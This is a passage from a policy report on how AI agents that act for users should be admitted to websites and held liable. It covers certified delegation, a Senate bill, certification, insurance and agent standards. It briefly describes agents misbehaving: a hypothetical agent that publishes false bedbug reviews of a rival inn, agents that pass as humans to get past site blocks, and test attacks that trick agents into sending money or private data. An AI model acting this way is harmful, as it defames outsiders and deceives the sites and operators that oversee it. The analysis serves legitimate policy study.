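| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation, best standard | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

Certified delegation beats both alternatives for any ceiling between 0.022 and 0.047, and its best version beats them in 13 of the paper's 14 variations on the model. (The draft still contains an instruction to check the list of variations against the simulation code before submission.)

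Protection from refusal alone raises the provider's investment only slightly, from 1.01 under platform control to 1.08 under user control. Investment rises to 1.96 because the standard requires it, and the paper acknowledges that a provider might not choose to invest that much without a subsidy, lower access fees or some other incentive.

Very little of the gain comes from safety, either. By the paper's formula, certification cuts the cost of harm from about 0.050 to 0.0305, and this reduction makes up roughly 2% of the improvement over platform control. The paper's results list a harm of 0.020 under certification, which matches neither the formula nor the paper's ceiling. A second simulation, loosely based on online shopping, assumes a market worth $50 billion a year. In that simulation, $3.73 billion of the annual gain comes from better investment and $0.05 billion from lower risk.

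These proportions follow from the assumptions. Harm starts at 0.15 in an economy that produces about 10, so there is little to prevent. The model also uses a single number for the provider's investment, so money spent on making the agent faster automatically makes it safer. Someone worried about hijacked accounts or lost rooms can accept the hold-up argument, but the simulations are little reason to think certification would protect outsiders.

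### A bill that would require access

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, comes close to certified delegation. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), shows how such a system might work.

It would apply to online services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Their users could appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them. The agent's provider would first register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, which could accept the provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or an approved independent certifier would evaluate each registration within 180 days. A certified agent would be presumed to meet its duties, but an opponent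 could rebut that presumption with evidence.

A platform could set reasonably necessary privacy and security standards, and it would have to make them public through the FTC. If it refused an agent under those standards, it would have to report why and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The platform could keep the agent out during that time, and the provider could then appeal to the FTC. Apart from those standards, the platform could refuse only agents whose provider hadn't registered, whose user had withdrawn consent, or that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity.

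The guesthouse in Lisbon is far too small for the bill to cover. The bill also leaves out agents that work in the user's own browser, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. It is written for agents that connect through a separate interface, which Perplexity's Assistant, the subject of Amazon's lawsuit, doesn't use.

### Platforms with agents of their own

A booking site with its own travel assistant has a reason to find fault with Errand's. It could set a security rule that only its own assistant meets, or give outside agents a slower connection. The draft bill tries to prevent this by requiring a "functionally equivalent" connection for competing agents. Somebody would have to judge whether two connections are equivalent. Goodman notes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that the European Union has found similar rules hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

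A platform may want to exclude agents even if they harm nobody. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform where an AI assistant chooses among three products for the shopper. In some cases the assistant makes shoppers better off and cuts the platform's profit. In others the platform's profit rises, sometimes while shoppers end up worse off. A platform that admits some assistants and refuses others may therefore be choosing them by their effect on its profit, and it could cite safety as the reason for either decision.

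*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that this matters more for agents than it did for websites. A traveller who suspects that a site is promoting expensive rooms can look elsewhere, or contact the owner directly for a second stay. A traveller who leaves the whole search to the site's assistant may never see the alternatives. The assistant also learns her habits over the years, which makes it more useful, harder to leave, and better placed to steer her. The paper calls for "agent advocates", which act only for their users and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

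They admit that nobody yet knows how to guarantee such loyalty, and that a company selling loyal agents today could change its mind later. Goodman adds that it may be hard to distinguish deliberate favouritism from an agent's honest mistake about what its user wants. She also doubts that current methods can produce reliable records of why an agent did something.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for platforms based on user choice. If the teacher is entitled to use a site, she should normally be able to use it through an agent, just as she can choose her browser. A platform should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and no more than necessary. Server load and fraud would be good reasons, but protecting the platform's own assistant would not. Protecting ad revenue might not be a good reason either, since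 people may lawfully use ad blockers.

The browser comparison works well for reading pages but less well for transactions, because a browser doesn't decide to reserve six rooms. Pattison and colleagues also say that an agent, unlike a friend who borrows a password, gets no private benefit from what it sees, though they accept that collecting training data during an errand would go beyond the user's permission. The software may not benefit, but the company running it might want the data.

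Loyalty to the user also does nothing for the other travellers, since a loyal agent would make the same six reservations. The draft bill has the same gap. It forbids an agent to cause foreseeable harm "to the user" and requires it to protect the user's data and follow the user's reasonable expectations, but it names no duty to sellers or bystanders. It does require the care of an ordinarily prudent person, which a court might stretch to cover strangers. The certification standard in *Delegation Rights* is better here because it limits how often an agent makes requests and protects other people's data.

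### Who certifies

*Delegation Rights* considers three candidates for deciding whether an agent gets in: the platforms themselves, a government agency, and independent technical certifiers under public supervision. Platforms know their own systems best, but they have a conflict of interest when they judge competitors' agents. A government agency has no rival product to protect, but it may be too slow for software that changes monthly. *Delegation Rights* leans towards the certifiers, at least where the platform competes with the agents it would be judging.

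An independent certifier can become a gatekeeper too. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (Nemethi, 2025) makes this complaint about Cloudflare. Anyone can use the signing method, but at the time operators had to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic before Cloudflare would recognise their agents. Cloudflare also dropped agents from its list if they became inactive. New agents need traffic to get recognised, but they have little because sites don't recognise them yet. Nemethi accepts that the vetting makes the list more useful to Cloudflare's customers.

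Having several certifiers would limit any one gatekeeper's power, but they might compete to be lenient. The draft bill bars certifiers that a single provider or platform owns, or that get most of their revenue from one. A certifier with twenty paying applicants would be allowed, but it would still depend on applicants for its income, as TRUSTe did.

Supervision by the FTC would be open to political pressure. Goodman points out that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. An administration could use that power to push the FTC to favour one company's agents or remove another's from the register. Published standards and a right of appeal would make such favouritism easier to spot, but a small company might go out of business before its appeal was decided.

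### Small and open-source operators

Certification has fixed costs, which are trivial for a large operator. Suppose it costs $100,000 a year. An operator with 3 million users would spend about 3 cents per user. One with 500 users would spend $200 per user, most of the $240 a year that each pays for a $20-a-month subscription.

*Delegation Rights* presents a related effect as an advantage. In its model, providers that can meet the standard cheaply get certified and the others don't, so certification separates good providers from bad ones. But a provider's costs can be low because it is careful or because it is big. If size lowers costs more than care does, the certificate is mostly a sign to the booking site that an agent comes from a large company.

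The draft bill counts a person who runs her own agent as a provider, so a teacher running OpenClaw would have to register with a federal agency before her agent could use the special connection. At first, she might only have to fill in a form. But if 100,000 people registered in one week, the FTC and its certifiers would have to evaluate more than 550 of them a day to finish within 180 days.

Lighter rules for less dangerous tasks would help both groups. *Delegation Rights* suggests a simple check for comparing products and much stricter checks for payments, messages to other people, and anything that can't be undone. A hobbyist's agent could then compare rooms freely and ask its owner to make the booking. Certifiers could also examine open-source software once instead of examining everyone who installs it, but they would still need a way to tell whether an owner had altered her copy.

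### Privacy

A site can't honour the teacher's right to send an agent unless it can tell that the agent has her permission. Taken literally, this requirement would end anonymous browsing for anyone who uses an agent. The teacher can read about guesthouses today without giving her name, but her agent would have to identify her.

Pattison and colleagues propose that where a person could have visited anonymously, the agent should show only that somebody authorised it, without naming them. Kapoor and colleagues similarly suggest a credential with an anonymised identifier, which would work like the licence plates described earlier. Under both proposals, users' privacy depends on whoever holds the link between the identifier and the name. If one company held these links for most agents, it could reconstruct much of what their users do online.

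Records raise a similar difficulty. The draft bill requires agents to keep real-time records of what they do and show them to the user on request. These records would help the teacher find out why she has a booking for March. They would also reveal a lot about her life, so the draft lets her have them deleted. But if her agent had harmed a guesthouse, she could delete evidence that the guesthouse's owner needed. A better rule might require agents to keep records of purchases and messages for as long as someone could dispute them, and to delete the browsing history much sooner.

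Other people's privacy can matter more than the user's. *Delegation Rights* contrasts shopping with a closed social network, where an agent that summarises the teacher's messages also reads what her friends wrote, and she can't give permission on their behalf. The paper finds a stronger case for platform control there, although a platform that already profits from those messages has a conflict of interest in protecting them.

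### The platforms' reply

Platforms say they should decide because they bear the consequences when an agent goes wrong. Pattison and colleagues say platforms told them that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. They reply that their rule lets platforms restrict agents based on cost.

That answer is reasonable for servers but works less well for rare, expensive mistakes. The bank in the earlier example earns $2 from a visit by a guarded agent and loses $600 on a visit by an unguarded one. Suppose the law makes it admit certified agents, and certifiers are right on 99 of every 100 visits. The bank earns $198 on the 99 good visits and loses $600 on the other, leaving it $402 worse off than if it had blocked them all. With the same certifiers, a booking site that also earns $2 on a good visit but loses only $6 on a bad one would make $192.

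Asking the certifiers to be more careful wouldn't be enough to protect the bank, because any test makes mistakes and a stricter certifier also rejects more good agents. The draft bill lets platforms charge for use beyond reasonable thresholds, in proportion to cost, complexity and risk. These charges suit an agent that loads too many pages, but they help less with one that behaves perfectly until it makes one bad transfer. The power to exclude agents that "repeatedly" facilitate fraud applies only after the bank has lost money.

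Some of the harm also falls on people whom no fee would compensate. Pattison and colleagues recount that in March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers noticed the agent and banned it after it said that it was an AI. The agent was fairly polite, but hundreds like it could take up all of the volunteers' time. Pattison and colleagues accept that communities like this may keep agents out when they can show such a harm.

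Banks and shops would have a much weaker objection if someone else had to cover the loss. The agent's provider could repay the $600, or the certifier that approved the agent could share the cost. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the bill would require platforms to give agents access, possibly giving attackers another way in, but has no rule for who pays when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised.

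## Can liability and insurance make operators pay for the harm?

In a hypothetical case, a woman runs a small inn in Vermont, and the owner of a rival inn installs OpenClaw on his laptop. He tells the agent to bring in more bookings and lets it post online without asking him. The agent publishes a dozen reviews falsely claiming that her rooms have bedbugs. Guests cancel, and she loses $30,000 before the reviews come down. She has never dealt with this agent or any other, and she wants her money back.

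The story is fictional, though it resembles what happened to Scott Shambaugh. To recover anything, she has to find the operator, show that he was at fault, show that his fault caused her loss, and then collect. Suppose she has a 50% chance of finding him, a 60% chance of then showing fault, and an 80% chance of then proving that it caused her loss. Her chance of winning is 24%, so her claim is worth $7,200 on average, even if he can pay in full. If a lawyer wants $10,000 up front, suing would cost her more than she could expect to recover, so she has no financial reason to sue and he pays nothing.

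### Finding the operator

The innkeeper can see only the names on the reviews. In the United States, she can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the review site to hand over its information about the accounts. Judges usually want some evidence that the posts are false before they issue such an order, because it can also expose people who post honest criticism.

The site may have an email address and a network address. The rival's internet provider can identify him from the network address unless he hides his traffic. If he had used Muse, the trail would lead to Meta, which should know whose account it was.

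The developer of the agent's model may also have records, because the requests that produced the reviews probably went through its servers. But the innkeeper can't tell from the reviews which developer to ask.

### Showing fault

The rival will say that he asked for bookings, not lies, but in California that wouldn't be enough. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that a California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping a claim just by saying that it acted autonomously. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it ruled against Air Canada after the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

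The innkeeper still has to show that her rival did something wrong. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) looks for guidance in agency law, which covers cases where one person acts for another. Under that law, an employer or client is liable for a human agent's wrongdoing if the agent had authority for it or the employer approved it afterwards. The employer is also liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. A similar rule for AI would suit this case well, since the rival let an agent post in public and never read what it wrote.

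Other parts of agency law fit AI agents badly. The less control someone has over an agent, the less likely they are to be liable for it, so an operator could avoid liability by not supervising. The usual penalties also depend on the agent caring about losing money, a job or a reputation. If the rival's employee had posted the reviews, the innkeeper could sue him and the rival could fire him, but software has no savings or career to lose.

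Yao suggests that courts use the agent's log to ask four questions about the harmful step:

- Had a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals and tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Did the agent have permission for the step?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that affects other people or can't be undone, without asking for confirmation?

Here the fake reviews served the user's goal of getting more bookings, and nobody approved them. Yao would compare this with hiring an independent contractor, who chooses how to do the job. A client generally isn't liable for a contractor's methods, so liability would tend to shift to whoever built or supplied an agent that could do this without approval. If the reviews had no connection to the user's goal, Yao would compare the agent to an employee who had abandoned the job for his own purposes. The user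 would then not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable, meaning liable even without proof of carelessness.

The comparison with a contractor is imperfect because the victim of a careless human contractor can sue the contractor, but the innkeeper cannot sue an agent. She would have to pursue OpenClaw's volunteers or a model company that never saw her rival's settings. The comparison could also excuse the operator who supervised least, the danger Kolt describes. Yao's discussion of Shambaugh's case partly avoids this problem, because the operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. That is a better starting point for the innkeeper's claim, since her rival chose to let the agent post without approval.

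### Tracing the cause

The model wrote the lie, perhaps after reading a third-party skill that recommended aggressive marketing. OpenClaw's software sent it to the review site, and the rival's settings allowed this. Each defendant can blame the others, which Kolt calls the "many hands problem".

Yao thinks long chains like this strain tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, because people are normally liable only for harm they could foresee, and neither the user nor the developer can predict which route an agent will take. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers this worry exaggerated, because the law requires people to foresee only the general kind of harm. For example, it is easy to foresee that an unsupervised marketing agent might publish something false about a competitor.

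The innkeeper has to show only that her rival's carelessness more likely than not caused her loss. Suppose he should have read every post before it went out, and experts agree that this would have stopped 40% of posts like these. Then his failure to read them probably made no difference, and she gets nothing. In medical cases, some courts compensate patients for the lost chance of a better outcome. The same approach would give her 40% of her $30,000 loss, or $12,000.

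Herbosch suggests extending the medical approach to AI, or shifting the burden of proof to the defendant. Shifting the burden would give operators and developers a strong reason to keep good logs. Yao proposes letting courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled the logging, so the rival couldn't help his case by wiping his laptop.

### How much of the law has to change?

Herbosch argues that tort law needs targeted changes, not an overhaul. Courts have long dealt with uncertain causes and complicated products, and AI is less exceptional than many legal scholars assume.

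But Herbosch doesn't think existing American law is good enough. Product liability usually treats an AI system's mistakes as a design problem, so the victim has to show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. Product liability also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as cancelled bookings. Herbosch would prefer developers to be strictly liable for most harm, except where the company using the agent made an informed choice or the public gets much of the benefit. A smaller step would be to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which makers are already strictly liable.

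Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, have more confidence in technical controls. They argue that existing law and engineering can manage agents if developers keep improving how they train models. Much of their case relies on APIs, which are official connections for sending specific requests from one program to another. An agent that reaches a shop through an API can do only what the shop has allowed. Desai and Riedl also oppose treating software as a legal person, because companies could use it to shield themselves from liability.

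This is reassuring for shops and their customers, but it wouldn't have helped the innkeeper. The agent used the review form as intended, and no technical limit on the form could have blocked false reports of bedbugs while allowing true ones. Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for neglecting third parties. Their criticism applies mainly to contracts, since Kolt does discuss the harm that agents do to outsiders.

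### When the operator can't pay

Suppose the innkeeper wins in court, but her rival owns almost nothing. Lawyers call such a person *judgment-proof*. In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell showed how being judgment-proof gives people less reason to be careful.

An agent with a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm has an expected harm of $10,000 a year. If its operator has only $20,000, victims can collect at most that amount, so the operator expects to pay 1% of $20,000, or $200 a year, even if every victim finds the operator and wins.

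A $500 guardrail that cut the chance of harm to 0.1% would prevent $9,000 of expected harm. But this operator bears 2% of the harm, so the guardrail would save it only $180, and the operator has no financial reason to buy it. In the earlier guardrail example, an operator bearing that share would spend about 41 cents instead of $9.

An operator may be unable to pay damages simply because it has little money, but a company can also arrange this deliberately by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with almost no money. Larger damages awards wouldn't help, because the operator already can't pay the smaller ones. For victims to be compensated, someone else has to be liable or money has to be set aside before the harm occurs.

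### Operators, developers or platforms?

Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. This gives a mixed answer in the innkeeper's case.

| Who pays | Could they have prevented the harm? | Could they pay? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, by requiring approval before each post | A large company could, but a hobbyist might not | Hard to find |
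| Model developer | Partly, by training the model to refuse and by cutting off abusers | Usually | Careful users help pay for careless ones |
| Platform | Partly, by detecting and removing fake reviews | Large ones could | More sites would block agents |

A large developer could easily pay for the harm. If one user in 10,000 caused a $30,000 loss each year, charging every user $3 a year would cover it. But the operator decides whether to supervise the agent, and would have less reason to do so if the developer always paid. One solution is to let the person harmed collect from either of them, and let the developer recover money from the operator afterwards. The developer would then have reason to identify its users, and might charge more for an agent that posts without approval.

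This works less well if the operator runs a downloaded model on his own computer, because the developer can't see what he is doing or cut him off. Specialised agents are another complication because, as Kolt notes, the law normally expects more of specialists. If developers of legal or medical agents, for example, faced a stricter standard, the richest companies might stop building them and leave the work to smaller companies that do it less safely.

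The platform is the least promising party to sue. In the United States, a law called Section 230 generally protects websites from claims over what their users post. In other cases, such as chargebacks and excessive page loads, the harm falls on the platform itself.

### The European directive leaves businesses out

In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness, even if they never bought or used it. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also relax the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove.

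However, only individuals can claim under the directive, not businesses, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or lost or corrupted data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, nor does data used professionally. A family might have a claim if an agent deleted their holiday photos. The inn's owner couldn't claim for a deleted reservation list or for her cancelled bookings, and a booking site would get nothing for server time or disputed orders.

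The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption may protect OpenClaw's volunteers, but not a company that sells a product built on their code.

The European Commission withdrew a planned companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with agents have renewed calls for such rules, including for harm during testing. For now, the Lisbon innkeeper would have to rely mainly on Portuguese law.

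### American proposals

Two drafts in the US Congress, neither of them law, would make it easier to hold developers liable. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, from October 2026, would help third parties sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

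The SAFE AI Act fits the innkeeper's case better than the European directive does, because it concerns harm to outsiders. She might be able to claim from a wealthy developer even if her rival had no money, but she would still have to find out which model wrote the reviews. Her claim could also depend heavily on the word "unintended", because the developer might argue that the rival wanted fake reviews all along. She would need the rival's instructions to the agent to show otherwise.

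Another approach is to offer companies protection from lawsuits if they submit to audits. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies, overseen by the government, certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. This would give developers a strong reason to apply, and judges would not have to decide what a careful developer does.

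A developer with full immunity would have no financial reason to do more than the auditor demands. If the audit missed a danger, the victim would bear the loss. A lenient certifier could leave outsiders worse off than no certifier, because its certificate would take away their right to sue. It would be safer to let developers use a certificate as evidence of care, which victims could rebut, or to grant immunity only to developers that carry insurance for the victims.

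### How insurance could help

Suppose the law required the operator with $20,000 to carry $1 million of liability insurance. With a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, the premium would have to be at least $10,000 a year. If the operator bought the $500 guardrail, the premium could fall to about $1,000. The operator would then save about $8,500 a year after paying for the guardrail, and victims could collect from the insurer.

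This works only if the insurer can tell whether the guardrail is running, which is one use for the audits and attestations described earlier. Otherwise, operators who run the guardrail pay the same premium as those who don't.

Requiring insurance matters too, because few people would voluntarily spend $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $200. But even a $1,000 premium might be too much for a hobbyist, so a sensible law would apply only to agents that can spend money, publish or change other people's systems.

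Insurers also have reason to be cautious. An insurer that covers 1,000 such operators, each with an independent 1% annual risk of a claim, can expect about ten claims a year. If the operators all use the same model and one flaw affects every copy, the insurer could face 1,000 claims at once, totaling $1 billion.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Ordinary business liability policies often cover defamation, so if the rival's business had one, it might have paid the innkeeper. In January 2026, however, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. One removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader AI exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals.

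Each insurer decides whether to use these exclusions, so an operator shouldn't assume its existing insurance covers its agent. An older policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover the harm, but the insurer could dispute the claim.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, including the cost of lawsuits by customers and third parties. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, also insures agents. These policies are voluntary, so they attract businesses with assets or customers to protect, and a judgment-proof hobbyist is unlikely to buy one.

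### Verifiable agent insurance

Customers can have trouble getting compensation as well. Hua and colleagues point out that standard business contracts from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 generally limited liability to twelve months of fees. They propose *verifiable agent insurance*, in which the company providing an agent sets money aside and pays a fixed amount when the agent breaks a specific promise. It works like this:

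1. **Promise.** The provider chooses a rule that a program can check, such as "email only people on this list." It sets a payout, say 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency), and deposits a reserve of 1 ether, enough for ten claims. A blockchain, a shared public record that no one party can rewrite, holds the deposit and a hash of the rule, so the provider can't quietly change the promise.
2. **Evidence.** Software in the agent's harness records each tool call, its result and any approval. After each record, it sends the user a signed hash of the log so far. The provider keeps the full log.
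3. **Claim.** A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and puts down a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails.
4. **Payment.** The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the hashes and runs the rule. If the agent broke the promise, the user gets the payout and the bond back. The user also wins if the log is missing or someone has altered it.

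The last rule solves one of the innkeeper's problems, because losing the evidence doesn't help an operator win a dispute. The system also added little overhead, with recording taking less than a tenth of a second per tool call and blockchain fees coming to less than a cent per session.

Hua and colleagues tested how well it detects broken rules using three existing sets of agent tasks. It found violations in 64% of the runs that contained any (451 of 709). When they changed two of the test systems to record more information, such as the user's approvals, the figure rose to 80%. It raised false alarms in about 7% of the runs without violations.

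Detection rates varied widely around the average. In tests where attackers tried to trick agents into actions such as sending them money or private data, the system detected 93% of the successful attacks. In simulated customer service, it caught only 18% of the runs with violations, or 60% when it had the better records. Transfers to forbidden accounts are easy to check automatically, but customer-service rules often depend on what somebody said in conversation. AI models supplied most of the labels for the customer-service and office tasks, and human reviewers disagreed with some of those labels.

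The design is also limited because it assumes that the provider installs the recording software honestly. A provider could break its own promise in a session it controls and drain the reserve before customers claim, though everyone would see that the money was gone. Each payout is a fixed sum, regardless of how much the user lost.

### Who can claim?

Verifiable agent insurance wouldn't pay the innkeeper anything, because only the user registered for a session can claim. She didn't take part in the session that produced the reviews and didn't know about it until afterwards. Even if she could claim, the system can't determine whether a review is defamatory. Hua and colleagues concluded that, for the same reason, their system couldn't have dealt with the post about Shambaugh.

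It could still discourage some harm to outsiders. A provider might promise that its agent won't load a page more than once an hour, which a program can easily check. If the teacher's agent exceeded that limit with its 1,008 page loads, the provider would lose money, so it would have a reason to enforce the limit. But the payout would go to the teacher, and the guesthouse would still have to pay for its own servers.

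## Will the market adopt guardrail standards by itself?

Suppose Errand earns $20 a month from each customer and would lose all of it if every website shut its agents out. Let f be the share of sites that admit only agents meeting some standard, and assume that an operator outside the standard loses the same share of its income. If meeting the standard costs c dollars per customer each month, Errand gains by adopting it when

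20f > c

A signature showing who runs the agent might cost 10 cents per customer, so it would pay off if more than 0.5% of sites asked for one. The $9 of guardrails from the earlier example would pay off only if more than 45% of sites demanded them.

Now suppose half of the agents that sites try to block get in anyway by working in their users' own browsers. Errand then loses only half as much by staying outside the standard, so the guardrails pay off only if more than 90% of sites demand them. If more than 55% of the blocked agents get in, the guardrails don't pay off even when every site demands them.

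Made-up numbers like these can't predict anything, but they illustrate why a market might adopt identity standards quickly and conduct standards slowly or never. Sites face a similar problem. Few will build a check for a mark that hardly any agent carries, so f can stay near zero even when everyone would be better off with a high f.

### What draws operators in

Access to websites is the most direct reward for adopting guardrail standards. The operator gains customers and the site gains some control, though both pay to set up the connection. Meta and Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, announced a shared standard for personal agents sixteen days after Amazon blocked Muse. The timing suggests that blocks get operators' attention, although the two companies had probably started work before September 20.

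Cloudflare can raise f without waiting for each site's owner to act. TinyFish's *The Counterparty Reflex* describes Cloudflare's plan to block agents by default on pages with ads from September 15, 2026, for new domains and for free customers who haven't changed their settings. Owners can override the default, but an owner worried about ad income has no reason to admit an agent just because it has good guardrails. The block therefore mostly pushes operators to negotiate or pay.

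Sites may also have more bargaining power now than they will later. Rijo reports Cloudflare's view that blocking an intermediary and asking users to switch it off "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic." Agents make up roughly 0.2% of visitors, so most sites can still refuse them without losing many visitors.

Payment networks can set conditions too. Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they may transact on its network, according to Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce*. This requires time and paperwork from operators. Banks and shops should get fewer disputed orders as a result, though neither Mastercard nor Visa has published figures showing this.

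An agent can also pay at a shop that hasn't adopted any agent standard. Stripe, which handles Muse's payments, says more than a million businesses accept its Link wallet. At other businesses, Link gives Muse a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase. The limit protects the teacher's money, but the shop can accept the card without knowing anything about Muse's guardrails.

Business purchasing has the best record of the three, since most products in the AI Agent Index had a documented compliance standard. The operator pays for the audit and presumably recovers the cost in its prices. The buyer and its own customers benefit most.

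### What lets them stay out

The easiest alternative to adopting any standard is to have an agent pass as a human, as some agents in the Index did. The operator and user gain access, while the risk falls on the site and on honest operators whose declared agents get blocked.

Joining a standard doesn't guarantee access either. Human-verification prompts have stopped agents even at Walmart, one of the companies behind Meta and Sierra's standard, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechCrunch story.

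A careless competitor can also undercut Errand by $9, which benefits the competitor and its customers at outsiders' expense. It's hard to say how much business a careful operator loses, because nobody has published a comparison of what guarded and unguarded agents cost.

An operator that wants to join a standard also has to choose among competing ones. When Meta and Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, Stripe and Shopify had already joined Visa's rival protocol (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). Stripe also worked with OpenAI on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (Consumer Reports, *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*). In July, Stripe joined Visa, Mastercard and American Express in backing x402, a payment protocol that began at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase (Dautner, 2026, *Visa, Stripe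 join AI protocol project*).

Stripe can afford to back several standards and wait to see which wins. A small shop or operator may have to build for each one or guess which will win. The problem is less serious than the number of standards suggests, because some companies are settling on shared methods. According to Cloudflare (2025), Visa, Mastercard and American Express all planned to use Web Bot Auth, the request-signing method described earlier. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are working on common protocols.

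Platforms with their own agents have mixed motives. Amazon blocks Muse, but it also supplies a vice-chair for a group writing agent authentication standards at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Amazon may want a good standard before it lets agents in, but it would also gain from a delay, because shoppers who want an agent on Amazon have to use Amazon's in the meantime.

### Who is writing the standards

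Cloudflare announced the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition on November 5, 2026, to take its ideas on agent identity to standards bodies including the IETF. Rijo reports that Cloudflare didn't name the members. So far the coalition has published only Cloudflare's position paper, which mostly concerns hosted agents and treats agents in the user's own browser separately. The paper's call for accountability is a principle that a site couldn't test an agent against.

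Meta and Sierra's standard, the Personal Agent Protocol or "Poppy", is much further along. They announced it on October 6 with partners including Walmart, Stripe and Shopify, and it had more than 100 partners when they released version 1.0 on November 13. These now include Visa and OpenAI, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum. Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page says the protocol is on for all Muse users and enabled for every Shopify merchant.

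A company using Poppy publishes a file that specifies how agents can connect and what they may do. The Personal Agent Protocol home page gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the user signs in, and requires the user's approval for a booking. This is a big improvement on handing over a password. Poppy restricts what an agent can do on one site, but the home page lists no requirement for guardrails inside the agent and no limit on how often the agent may load a page.

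Adoption figures for Poppy should be read with some caution. On November 17, Park checked the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury and found that all four still used version 0.4 of Poppy, which doesn't work with version 1.0. Of the three companies Sierra named as live users, Mercury and Turkish Airlines had working features, while the lender Synchrony was still exploring what to offer.

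The IETF's Web Bot Auth draft covers only identity. Cloudflare told the working group that signing would be free to deploy, which helps explain why operators might accept it. The FIDO Alliance's work also covers the user's permission. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* lists the alliance's aims as verifiable user instructions, agent authentication, and trusted delegation for purchases.

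The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, comes closer to addressing conduct. It asked for comments by March 9, 2026 on the security of agent systems and how to measure it, but the request doesn't oblige operators to do anything (Bouzoukas, 2026, *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*). The most ambitious plan comes from a community group at the W3C, the web's main standards body. The group may publish guardrail profiles for agents of different abilities and ways to tie an agent's claims to secure hardware. Anyone can propose such a group, and its documents aren't official W3C standards.

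| Group | Published so far | Identity and permission | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Delegation | Position paper from Cloudflare | Yes | General principle of accountability |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Version 1.0 | Yes | Only which actions each site allows |
| IETF Web Bot Auth group | Draft standard | Identity only | No |
| FIDO Alliance | Aims and designs from members | Yes | Only keeping to approved actions |
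| CAISI | Request for comments | Not the main subject | Security and its measurement |
| W3C community group | List of planned documents | Yes | Planned |

Some conduct rules have been written. Cloudflare's *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles* proposes that bots must not flood sites with traffic or deceive them, but this leaves open how many requests make a flood. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful when broad aims turn into defined requirements, common tests and evidence. "Load the same page no more than once an hour" would be a defined requirement, but so far none of these groups has published a rule like that for personal agents.

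### How email senders came to authenticate

Email had a similar problem. Anyone could forge a sender's address, and for years many senders didn't use the tools for catching this because their messages were delivered anyway. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, DKIM adds a signature, and DMARC, introduced in 2012, lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails the checks.

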